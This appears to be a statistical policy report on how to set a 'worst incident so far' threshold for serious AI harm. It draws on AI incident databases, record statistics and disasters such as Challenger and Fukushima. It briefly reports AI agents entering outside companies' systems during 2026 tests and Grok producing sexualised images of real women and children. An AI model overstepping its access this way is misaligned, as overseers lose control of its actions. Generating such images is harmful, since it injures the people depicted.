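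The best-documented civilian cases involve far fewer deaths, and the link to AI is clearest in road crashes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after failing to recognise her correctly, while the safety driver was not watching the road. Three people died in China in March 2025 when a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after its driver-assistance system warned the driver to take over. Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to judge because transcripts don't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

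| What counts | Worst event with a usable count | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any automated system, with related crashes combined | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 |
| Any automated system, with each crash separate | First 737 MAX crash, 2018 | 189 |
| Systems that learn from data, military use included | Minab, if AI's role is confirmed | 157 |
| Systems that learn from data, civilian use only | Road crashes | 1 to 3 in the best-documented cases |

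A civilian AI accident that killed 50 people would be the worst incident so far under the last definition, but far from the worst under the others.

### The worst case by money lost

The fraud most often cited cost the engineering firm Arup $25.6 million. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call on which fraudsters used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) to pose as his colleagues. The link to AI is strong because he had been suspicious of the original email, and the call persuaded him to send the money. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses the $25.6 million figure as an example of serious harm.

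A larger loss than Arup's also has a connection to AI. Zillow, an American property company that used an algorithm to help set its offers for houses, wrote down the value of the houses it held by $304 million in the third quarter of 2021 and closed its house-buying business. That is about twelve times the Arup loss, but the link to AI is weaker because managers chose how many houses to buy and how much to rely on the forecasts, and the housing market was unusually hard to predict that year.

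Falls in share prices can produce much larger figures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual error. The shares later recovered. Counting such losses may explain why Giudici and colleagues found ten incidents with the top rating for direct financial harm in the MIT tracker's June 2026 data. Under MIT FutureTech's definitions, that rating means a loss of at least $100 billion. Ten losses of that size are hard to believe unless the model's ratings included market value, used a different scale or were wrong.

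### The worst case by people affected

In late December 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, let users turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports an estimate that Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated 3 million over 11 days, or more than 11,000 an hour on average, so 6,700 was probably not the peak. Grok certainly made the images, although users asked for them. The number of victims is much less certain, because one person may appear in hundreds of images and some images may show nobody real.

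An even larger figure concerns mental distress. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, with some probably in both groups.

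These numbers don't measure ChatGPT's effect on its users. Many of the 800 million users would be in crisis even without a chatbot, and some may have turned to it because they were in crisis. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without access. But if ChatGPT worsened even 1 per cent of the 1.2 million cases, it would be harming 12,000 people a week.

The databases are poorly suited to recording standing harm. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident "eventy", because it requires a risk to have materialised in an event. If a study reports only a pattern, editors file it as an "issue". The MIT tracker also rates incidents one at a time and leaves out harm that builds up across many. Standing harm could therefore be worse than any recorded incident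 and still not count as the worst incident.

Simpler software has also harmed people on this scale. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people who had received welfare payments. The court record documents both the numbers and the cause unusually clearly. But the software mostly just averaged people's yearly income, so whether Robodebt holds a record for AI harm again depends on what counts as AI.

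### The nearest miss

In September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year. An analyst had used an AI chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo as components related to nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) adds that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation. Commenting on CNN's report in *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now*, Hayes (2026) writes that planes had already taken off and that the analyst had also used AI to write up the findings.

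This account comes entirely from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. If they are right, the chatbot's role is clear, and the event meets the database's test for near harm because people outside the system stopped it. It is much less clear how close the event came to disaster. One source said the report "almost started a war", but a boarding might not have led to shooting, and shooting might not have led to war. A 1 in 100 chance of a war that killed 100,000 people gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, while a 1 in 10,000 chance gives 10. Nobody can say which chance is closer to the truth, so near misses cannot be ranked the way accidents can.

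Other candidates include the 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside companies' systems during tests. If older automated systems count, a Soviet false alarm in September 1983 was probably a closer call with a worse outcome at stake. An early-warning system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

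### What distorts the record

Journalists largely determine what enters these collections. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media scrutiny. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many incidents from rich countries, well-known companies and the English-language press, and too few that happened inside private organisations. About half of recently reported incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Part of that share must reflect real growth in deepfakes, but reporters can also find a fake video much more easily than a bad automated decision in a company's files.

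The database can also influence news coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from early 2026. The database's blog stated that deepfake fraud was now "a default business model", and four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline crediting a "study" with finding such fraud on an industrial scale.

Wider deployment is another difficulty. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* explains that a raw count of incidents combines how often people report them, how widely they use the technology and how often each use causes harm. Wider use also makes a record-breaking incident more likely, even if the technology is no more dangerous than before.

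Late discovery can change a record after people have relied on it. The self-driving car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied were reported after an average of 170 days. AI's role in an incident can take far longer to emerge. A man stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024, and the AI Incident Database added the attack in September 2026, after the indictment had revealed that he used ChatGPT to plan it. Such cases are a particular problem for the OECD's monitor, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and later articles are likely to become a separate event.

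Suppose a self-driving bus had killed 20 people in March 2026. On the evidence available that month, the crash would have been the worst accident so far involving a system that learns from data. But if the Pentagon later confirms that AI was responsible for the Minab strike, the record was already 157 deaths several days before the crash, so the crash did not break it. An authority that had opened an investigation because of the record would have been mistaken about the record, but would have had little reason to regret investigating.

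Military use adds secrecy to the delay. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), the US military still had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the Minab strike by September, though it had tightened its checks on targets, partly by using more AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, but the database's admission criteria make no exception for them. If regulators included the Minab strike, every civilian accident that killed fewer than 157 people would fall below the threshold, which would be far lower without the strike.

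### Checking the database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars in California are a rare case where researchers can measure these distortions, because companies that test them must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. Drawing on public health methods, they defined six phases that a type of harm can pass through, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". They then assigned a phase to each month, once from the database and once from the mandatory reports.

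The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Allowing for delays in reporting did not improve agreement much. The study gives the period as 85 months, but its stated dates, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. This discrepancy is unlikely to explain why kappa is so low.

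The phases could not match in 46 of the 85 months, because the database had no incidents in those months while the state received at least one collision report every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months, or one in three, compared with about one in five expected by chance. That agreement is still far too weak to show a regulator whether a danger is growing.

The study also illustrates how deployment affects incident counts. The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while the rate per million miles driven appeared to fall. The researchers attribute the incidents to more driving rather than worse driving. Their evidence for a falling rate is thin, since chance could easily have produced a decline of that size (p = 0.274).

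A database doesn't have to pass this test fully to support a worst-so-far threshold, because the threshold depends on one extreme event and not on the monthly trend. Reporters usually cover deaths even if they ignore minor collisions, so the database is probably better at capturing the worst civilian crash than at counting crashes. It loses that advantage when the harm is secret, gradual or hard to trace to AI.

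Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts should judge the phase of each harm, using the database alongside what they know about the technology. To show how this might work, they used the news reports to identify when Waymo and Cruise, two driverless car operators, expanded or withdrew. But they had already compared the database with the state's mandatory data, so they knew much of what a panel would have to discover. A fair test would give the news reports to experts who had not seen the mandatory data.

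## Calculating how a worst-so-far threshold behaves

Even if the databases were perfect and everyone agreed on the death toll of every AI incident, a worst-so-far threshold would have some awkward properties, which a little arithmetic can predict. Take ten imaginary incidents, in the order they happened, with these numbers of deaths:

3, 5, 2, 8, 7, 6, 40, 12, 30, 35

Under a worst-so-far rule, four of the ten incidents count as serious: those that killed 3, 5, 8 and 40 people. The first always counts because nothing came before it. The last three incidents killed another 77 people in total, but none of them counts. Under a fixed threshold of 10 deaths, the last four incidents count, but the first six, which killed 31 people in total, do not.

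Early on, the worst-so-far rule has the advantage of picking up small incidents that may be the first sign of a new danger. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a number. The fixed threshold does well here partly because 10 happens to suit the series, whereas a threshold of 50 would have caught nothing.

The result also depends on the order in which the incidents happen, which is a matter of luck. If the same ten incidents had happened in order from least to most deadly, all ten would have counted. If the one with 40 deaths had come first, only that one would have counted. With a fixed threshold of 10 deaths, the same four count in any order.

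### How often a new record occurs

Mathematicians call an event that exceeds all earlier ones a record, and have studied records since the 1950s. The simplest results assume that events are independent and all come from the same continuous probability distribution, so two events never tie.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the *n*th event is a record is 1/*n* because, as Krug explains in *Records in a changing world*, each of the first *n* events is equally likely to be the largest. The shape of the distribution makes no difference. The tenth accident has a 10 per cent chance of being the worst so far whether typical accidents kill three people or three thousand.

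Adding up these chances gives the expected number of records in *n* events, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n*. This sum grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of *n* plus 0.58, and is 2.9 for ten events. The imaginary series has four records, which is not unusual, since the chance of four or more is about 29 per cent.

The same reasoning gives the chance of a long run of events without a new record. After *n* events, the next *k* will include a new record exactly when the largest of all *n* + *k* events is among the last *k*, which has probability *k*/(*n* + *k*). The chance of no new record is therefore *n*/(*n* + *k*).

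| Events so far | Expected records so far | Chance that the next event is a record | Chance of no record in the next 100 events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.9 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.1% | 91% |

Setting *n*/(*n* + *k*) equal to one half gives *k* = *n*, so the median wait for the next record is about as many events as have already happened. If there are ten incidents a year, a regulator who has seen 100 of them has an even chance of waiting more than ten years for the next record, and a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than ninety.

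The mean wait for the next record is infinite. It equals the sum of the chances that the wait lasts longer than 0 events, 1 event, 2 events and so on. That sum is *n*/*n* + *n*/(*n* + 1) + *n*/(*n* + 2) + ..., which grows without limit. Some event will eventually break any record, but the current record may be so extreme that breaking it takes an enormous number of events, and these rare cases are long enough to make the average infinite. Krug notes that if you know when the latest record occurred, your best guess for the one before it is about halfway back to the start, but you can give no finite expected date for the next one.

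It is also normal for a record to stand for a long time. *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series* (Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr, 2017) reports that the longest-lasting record in a long series of independent events stands, on average, for about 62 per cent of the series. The chance that this record is also the current one is about 62 per cent. So if no AI accident in the twenty years after 2027 were as bad as one that year, this would be weak evidence that AI had become safer, because it could easily happen with no change in the danger.

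### How far the threshold jumps

The shape of the distribution affects the size of records but not their timing. Disaster researchers often use a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest possible event and a lower exponent *a* means a heavier tail. If *a* = 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare. If *a* = 0.5, they are only about three times as rare.

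Suppose the current record is *R*. The next record must be larger than *R*, so the chance that it exceeds *cR* is (*m*/*cR*)^*a* divided by (*m*/*R*)^*a*, or *c*^(−*a*). *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (Alcalde, Gouet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact, that the ratio of each record to the previous one follows a Pareto distribution with the same exponent as the events. Setting *c*^(−*a*) to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/*a*), so the median next record is twice as large as the current one if *a* = 1 and four times as large if *a* = 0.5. There is a one in ten chance that the next record is at least 10 times as large if *a* = 1, and at least 100 times as large if *a* = 0.5.

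Real disasters often have exponents in this range. The table applies the formula to estimates that Chen and Wang (2024) collect in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, and to a figure for American insured catastrophes from *Black swans or dragon kings*. That figure is based on the largest tenth of losses.

| Type of loss | Exponent *a* | Median ratio of next record to current one |
| --- | --- | --- |
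| Nuclear accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| Windstorms | about 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Banks' operational losses, such as fraud | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| US insured catastrophes, 1990–2004 | 0.97 | 2.0 |

Deaths seem to follow a similar pattern. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) found power-law tails with similar exponents for wars and natural disasters. But there are usually too few very large events to establish the shape of the tail. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) concluded from 2,500 years of data that pandemic deaths are extremely heavy-tailed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that distributions with thinner tails could explain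 them equally well.

The disagreement affects the size of the jumps but not the waiting times between them. With an exponential distribution, each record exceeds the last by the same amount on average, as Wergen (2012) explains in *Records in stochastic processes*. As the record rises, the average jump shrinks if the distribution has a thinner tail and grows if it has a heavier one.

Cyberattacks offer a recent example with more data. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for incidents with several victims. The search found more than 150 small incidents ("kittens") and four known catastrophes. The paper measured size by the number of victims because the claims did not show the full economic loss. A power law was plausible, with events becoming 5 to 7 times rarer for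 each tenfold increase in size. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.70 to 0.85, which means the median new record would be 2.3 to 2.7 times the size of the old one.

They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion. This is a long extrapolation from five years of claims, and the number of victims is only a rough guide to cost. If such an event happened next year, a worst-so-far threshold would rise a hundredfold. If events as large as the old record kept happening about every five years, about 40 of them would fall below the new threshold, on average, before anything exceeded it.

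Alcalde and colleagues also work out how many near-records to expect while one record stands. If *a* = 1, an average of nine events will reach at least a tenth of the record without beating it, however high the record is. But the rule leaves out more deaths as the record rises. Further calculation shows that these events would kill about 92 people in total if the record is 40 deaths, and about 9,200 if it is 4,000.

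Nobody has a good estimate of the exponent for AI incidents, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control the most extreme risks.

### When incidents become more common

The calculations so far have counted events rather than years. If the number of incidents grows every year, records can keep occurring at a steady pace. The statistician Mark Yang studied this in 1975 to see whether a growing number of athletes could explain how often Olympic records were broken. In his model, the chance that a year contains a new record is the number of events that year divided by the total number of events through the end of that year.

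Suppose there are 10 incidents in the first year, then 20, 40, 80 and 160. The fifth year has 160 of the 310 incidents so far, so it has a 52 per cent chance of containing the worst one. As doubling continues, the chance settles at one half. In general, if incidents multiply by *g* each year, the chance approaches (*g* − 1)/*g*. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and at that rate the chance would be one in three. Newspapers could truthfully report a new worst AI accident every two or three years even if each use of AI remained as safe as before.

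The threshold also rises quickly. With *a* = 1, the largest of twice as many events is typically twice as large, so if incidents double every year, the threshold tends to double too. After ten doublings it would be roughly a thousand times higher. The tenth year of the example would have 5,120 incidents, but on average fewer than one would set a record. A fixed threshold has the opposite problem of triggering too many alarms. If one incident in 100 exceeds it, the expected number of alarms rises from 0.1 in the first year to about 51 in the tenth.

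Yang's formula can also serve as a benchmark. He estimated that the pool of athletes grew by about 8 per cent from one Olympics to the next, which gives a 7 per cent chance of a new record at each Games. Actual records fell much more often, so he concluded that population growth was not the main reason for them. Later researchers modelled athletes who were themselves improving. A regulator could similarly conclude that AI incidents are probably becoming more severe if they break records far more often than growth in their number would explain.

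### Comparing the rules

The imaginary series shows how differently the rules can classify the same events. The indexed threshold in the table starts at 10 deaths and rises by 10 per cent with each incident, to keep pace with a growing number of users. The percentile rule counts the worst incident in each group of five.

| Rule | Incidents that count, by deaths | Deaths in those incidents | Deaths in the others |
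| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst so far | 3, 5, 8, 40 | 56 | 92 |
| Fixed at 10 | 40, 12, 30, 35 | 117 | 31 |
| Indexed, starting at 10 | 40, 30, 35 | 105 | 43 |
| Worst fifth of each five | 8, 40 | 48 | 100 |

Under the percentile rule, an incident with 8 deaths counts as serious and one with 35 does not, because the first happened in a mild period and the second in a bad one. Any rule that selects a constant share of current events has this defect. The percentile rule will classify one incident in five as serious, however deadly incidents become.

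A larger example shows the difference between more incidents and deadlier ones, which a regulator would want to tell apart. Suppose AI has caused 100 incidents a year for ten years, each killing at least one person. Deaths per incident follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1, so one incident in ten kills ten or more people. In the eleventh year, either AI use doubles and causes twice as many incidents, or use stays the same and each incident kills twice as many people.

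| Year 11 | Fixed at 10 deaths: expected alarms | Indexed to use: expected alarms | Worst tenth of the year: alarms | Worst so far: chance of any alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9% |
| Twice as many incidents | 20 | 10 | 20 | 17% |
| Each incident twice as deadly | 20 | 20 | 10 | 17% |

A threshold indexed to use hides growth in the number of incidents, and the percentile rule hides growth in their severity. The fixed threshold shows both kinds of growth but does not separate them. Under the worst-so-far rule, the most likely outcome in all three cases is no alarm.

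A percentile of past years works better as a threshold than a percentile of the current year. If the threshold is the level that a tenth of incidents exceeded over the previous ten years, and severity doubles in the eleventh year, there are 20 alarms that year. The number then falls back towards 10 as the deadlier years enter the baseline, so officials have about a decade to notice the increase.

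Percentiles are also sensitive to how many small events people report. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) examined 4,055 records of losses and deaths from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the EU between 1980 and 2023. The number of extreme losses each year stayed fairly stable, but their share of all recorded losses fell, probably in part because people reported more of the smaller ones. If a database grows from 100 events to 200 only because it now includes minor incidents, the worst tenth grows from 10 events to 20, and the threshold drops.

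Averages are worse baselines. In the imaginary series, the first six incidents have a mean toll of 5.2 deaths, and the seventh alone raises it to 10.1. If *a* is 1 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, and the average of past events never settles, however long the record becomes. Real death tolls are finite, but Chen and Wang argue that models with an infinite mean often fit the available data better than models with a finite mean. When the mean may be infinite, they recommend statistics based on the ranking of events. A rolling percentile is based on ranking, so it is a steadier baseline than a rolling average.

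Loosening the worst-so-far rule, so that any incident at least half as bad as the worst one counts, only delays the problem. In the imaginary series, this brings in eight of the ten incidents, including those with 30 and 35 deaths. But a formula in Wergen's review implies that the chance that the *n*th incident counts is about 2/*n* when *a* = 1, which is double the original chance but still shrinks towards zero. Lowering the bar to a tenth of the record raises the chance to about 10/*n*, so the 10,000th incident would have only about a one in a thousand chance of counting.

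### When the assumptions fail

AI incidents are unlikely to be independent, because thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, with the same faults. Suppose 100 incidents come from 20 separate faults, each of which causes five incidents with the same death toll. The expected number of records is then 3.6, the same as for 20 independent incidents, rather than the 5.2 expected for 100. A record accident can also lead to better safeguards, which may make later incidents milder and lengthen the wait for the next record. The absence of alarms does not show whether a long wait is due to better safeguards or luck.

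Short-lived dependence makes little difference in a long series, according to Godrèche and colleagues, but strong dependence can change the results completely. Their main example is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step up or down. A walk of 1,000 steps has about 36 records on average, compared with 7.5 for independent events. Death tolls probably don't behave like a random walk, since a minor accident can happen the day after a catastrophe. A running measure of harm, such as the number of people a widely used product is harming at any one time, might behave like one.

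Rising severity produces more records, but sometimes only a few more. If the values rise by a constant amount from one event to the next, on top of random variation with a finite mean, the chance of a record settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero. With heavy tails, even a much larger increase in severity can add few records. Krug considers events whose typical size grows as a power of *n*. If it grows in proportion to *n* and *a* = 1, the chance of a record is about 2/*n* instead of 1/*n*. The typical size of the thousandth incident would then be a thousand times that of the first, yet 1,000 incidents would produce only about 13 records, compared with 7.5 if severity did not rise.

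Counting incidents can also miss such a change. In the self-driving car data, Abraham and colleagues found that severity-weighted scores may have risen while the number of incidents stayed level. The evidence is weak (p = 0.078), and they classified only three incidents as substantial.

If a database always misses the same sorts of incident, the formulas still work for the incidents it includes, because those come from one unchanging distribution. The formulas fail when coverage changes. For example, a database that starts to collect minor incidents will gain many entries, but hardly any of them will set a record, which could look like an improvement in safety.

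Death tolls are also whole numbers, so ties are common when most fatal incidents kill one or two people. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (2012) shows that ties reduce the number of new records if an event has to exceed the old maximum. A threshold of "worse than any previous incident" will therefore produce fewer alarms than one of "at least as bad as the worst previous incident". With heavy tails, the difference shrinks as the series grows, but it could decide many of the early classifications of AI accidents, because most have caused few deaths so far.

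An error in the worst event's toll is the most damaging kind, because every later comparison depends on that figure. The figure is also more likely than most to be too high, since an overestimate can put an event at the top of the list. If investigators cut the toll of the seventh imaginary incident from 40 to 28, the incidents that killed 30 and 35 people would both become records, after officials had already decided that neither was serious.

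## Organisations that treated past experience as the limit

The next record is often several times worse than the last, but people in charge of dangerous systems have repeatedly planned as if it would not be. Investigators have reconstructed how this happened at NASA before 1986, among American insurers before 1992 and at a Japanese electricity company before 2011. These organisations were deciding what to tolerate or prepare for, not defining serious harm, so the cases bear on harm thresholds only by analogy. They also can't show how often such planning ends in disaster, because inquiries examine it only after it fails.

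### The space shuttle's O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The commission's chapter *An Accident Rooted in History* traces how the two organisations came to accept more and more damage to the rings.

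| Date | Erosion of a primary ring, in inches | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original design | None expected | |
| November 1981 | 0.053 | No discussion at the review before the next flight |
| March 1984 | Up to 0.090 predicted | Acceptable, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 missing |
| April 1985 | 0.171, and the ring never sealed | A formal constraint on launches, which NASA waived for every later flight |

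The margin accepted in 1984 was only about 5 per cent. The 1985 damage, in a joint at the rocket's nozzle, was nearly double the predicted maximum, and gas also burned the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, called this a new and significant event and imposed the constraint. He told the Commission that the constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". A commissioner suggested that NASA's criteria for flight had loosened as its experience of erosion grew, and Mulloy agreed that they had for the ring that failed to seal.

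So a test of "worse than before" did raise an alarm in 1985, but it had little effect. Mulloy could waive the constraint himself, and senior managers apparently did not know about it. Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system recorded the problem as closed, after a request to clear items open for more than six months. Mulloy said the entry was a mistake. The Commission concluded that NASA had allowed major problems to drop out of its reporting system by tracking only anomalies "outside the data base" of earlier flights.

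NASA's leak tests were also making the damage more common, and so easier to regard as normal. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in two steps, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent and then to 88 per cent.

The night before the launch, managers looked for a link between cold weather and damage by comparing only the flights that had suffered damage, and saw no pattern. They would have seen one if they had included the undamaged flights. All four launches with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or warmer. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

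Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers first recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. NASA's *The Challenger Accident* recounts that company executives and NASA managers rejected a delay. Both sides relied on past flights. The engineers treated the coldest one as the limit of what anyone knew, which is a sound reason to stop. Because earlier flights had survived damage, the managers took it as evidence that the next flight would survive too.

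The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, criticised that inference in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment. Feynman compared the rings to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

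A run of successes is also weak evidence about how often rare failures happen. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The programme had flown 24 successful missions before Challenger was lost on the 25th. Even at 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent, so nobody could conclude from the record that management was right.

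Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had been loosened in a similar way. American aviation regulators counted a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. Some at NASA argued that only a complete fracture should count, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Redefining failure can make a threshold of "no failures" meaningless without changing its wording.

NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the joint and created a new safety office. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam from the fuel tank struck the wing. Investigators found that foam had hit shuttles so often that managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem.

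### Drift or decision?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave this process its usual name, the *normalisation of deviance*, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People depart from their own standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes part of the standard. She described a repeating sequence at NASA in which a sign of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk and the shuttle flies. The successful flight then becomes evidence in the next review. Vaughan was explaining how an organisation reasons. Psychologists have separately studied whether individual perception drifts in a similar way.

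Vaughan argued that NASA's managers were mostly following the rules, and that engineers took part in the drift. Good evidence supports the second claim. In February 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, Thiokol's presentation called the damage "not desirable but ... acceptable".

Her critics' most serious charge is that she attributes to culture what powerful people did knowingly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued this in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. Several engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In 1977, Leon Ray of NASA called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and in July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned that a failure could kill people. On the eve of the launch, a Thiokol executive told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. According to NASA's own history, the Commission believed that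 managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

The two explanations seem to fit different years. Drift explains 1981 to 1984 well, when few people objected to each small step, but it explains the last six months poorly, because by then people were objecting explicitly and in writing. This matters when drafting a threshold, because a fixed number can expose gradual drift but can't stop a manager who is free to waive it.

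### Fukushima's design tsunami

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained permits for its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s and early 1970s, Japan had no guideline on tsunami heights. Designers used the highest level in the records they considered, which was 3.122 metres above the local reference level, measured after an earthquake in Chile in 1960, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*. The choice of records greatly affected this height, because in 1896 a tsunami had reached 38 metres on the Sanriku coast farther north and killed about 22,000 people.

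In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for assessing tsunami heights, which eventually gave estimates of 5.4 to 6.1 metres for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The same year, a government research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the offshore trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. The government's disaster council left that stretch out of its 2006 report, which planned for earthquakes that had occurred repeatedly.

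In 2008 TEPCO calculated that the research body's scenario would produce a flood of up to 15.7 metres at the plant, a result later disclosed by inquiries. TEPCO regarded the calculation as hypothetical because the engineers' method assumed no tsunami source off Fukushima. In June 2009 it asked the Society to study the question. It took no interim precautions and the regulator did not insist on any, according to an account of a later official inquiry republished by ICSF, an organisation that supports fishing communities.

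On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high towards the plant, four times the original design height and more than twice the revised one. It flooded the ground around the first four reactors, which was 10 metres above the reference level, to a depth of up to 5.5 metres. The flood knocked out almost all the power, and three reactors melted down.

The 2008 calculation had come very close to the highest flood level around those four reactors, about 15.5 metres. TEPCO points out that the earthquake was larger than either scenario it had been examining, but a sea wall has to hold back the water whatever the size of the earthquake. TEPCO had looked beyond the historical record and then waited for better evidence before acting on what it found.

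Another company's plant, at Onagawa, was closer to the epicentre but stood higher, at 14.8 metres above the sea, partly because an engineer at the company had insisted on taking account of a tsunami in the year 869. The ground sank by about a metre in the earthquake, and a wave of about 13 metres fell just short of the main site. Since 2013, Japan's new nuclear regulator has required every plant to prepare for a tsunami larger than any in the historical record.

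### Hurricane Andrew

Until 1992 the costliest hurricane for American insurers was Hugo, which struck South Carolina in 1989 and cost them $4.2 billion. Karen Clark, who had founded a company that estimated losses by simulating storms, recalled in Insurance & Technology's *Catastrophe Modelers Credit Hurricane Andrew with Jump-Starting Business* that many in the industry had come to see $7 billion as the maximum loss. Lecomte and Gahagan (1998) report in *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* that many weather experts put the worst case below $10 billion.

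Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Clark's company, which sold catastrophe models, had estimated within hours that losses could exceed $13 billion, but few clients believed it. Clark recalls in *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today* that someone at Lloyd's of London reasoned that Andrew's losses had to be smaller than Hugo's, because Hugo had hit the city of Charleston while Andrew had missed Miami. But Florida's population had doubled between 1970 and 1990, during a quiet period for hurricanes. Insurers were judging their possible losses from the premiums they collected, which had grown more slowly than the value of the property.

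Actuaries' usual methods had a similar weakness, because they based prices on rolling baselines of past losses. These baselines were often five or ten years long, and later at least twenty for catastrophes. Chernick's *Pricing the Hurricane Peril* shows that even thirty years can mislead. From 1920 to 1949, hurricanes struck Texas 31 per cent more often than their 97-year average, and from 1950 to 1979 they struck 39 per cent less often than that average.

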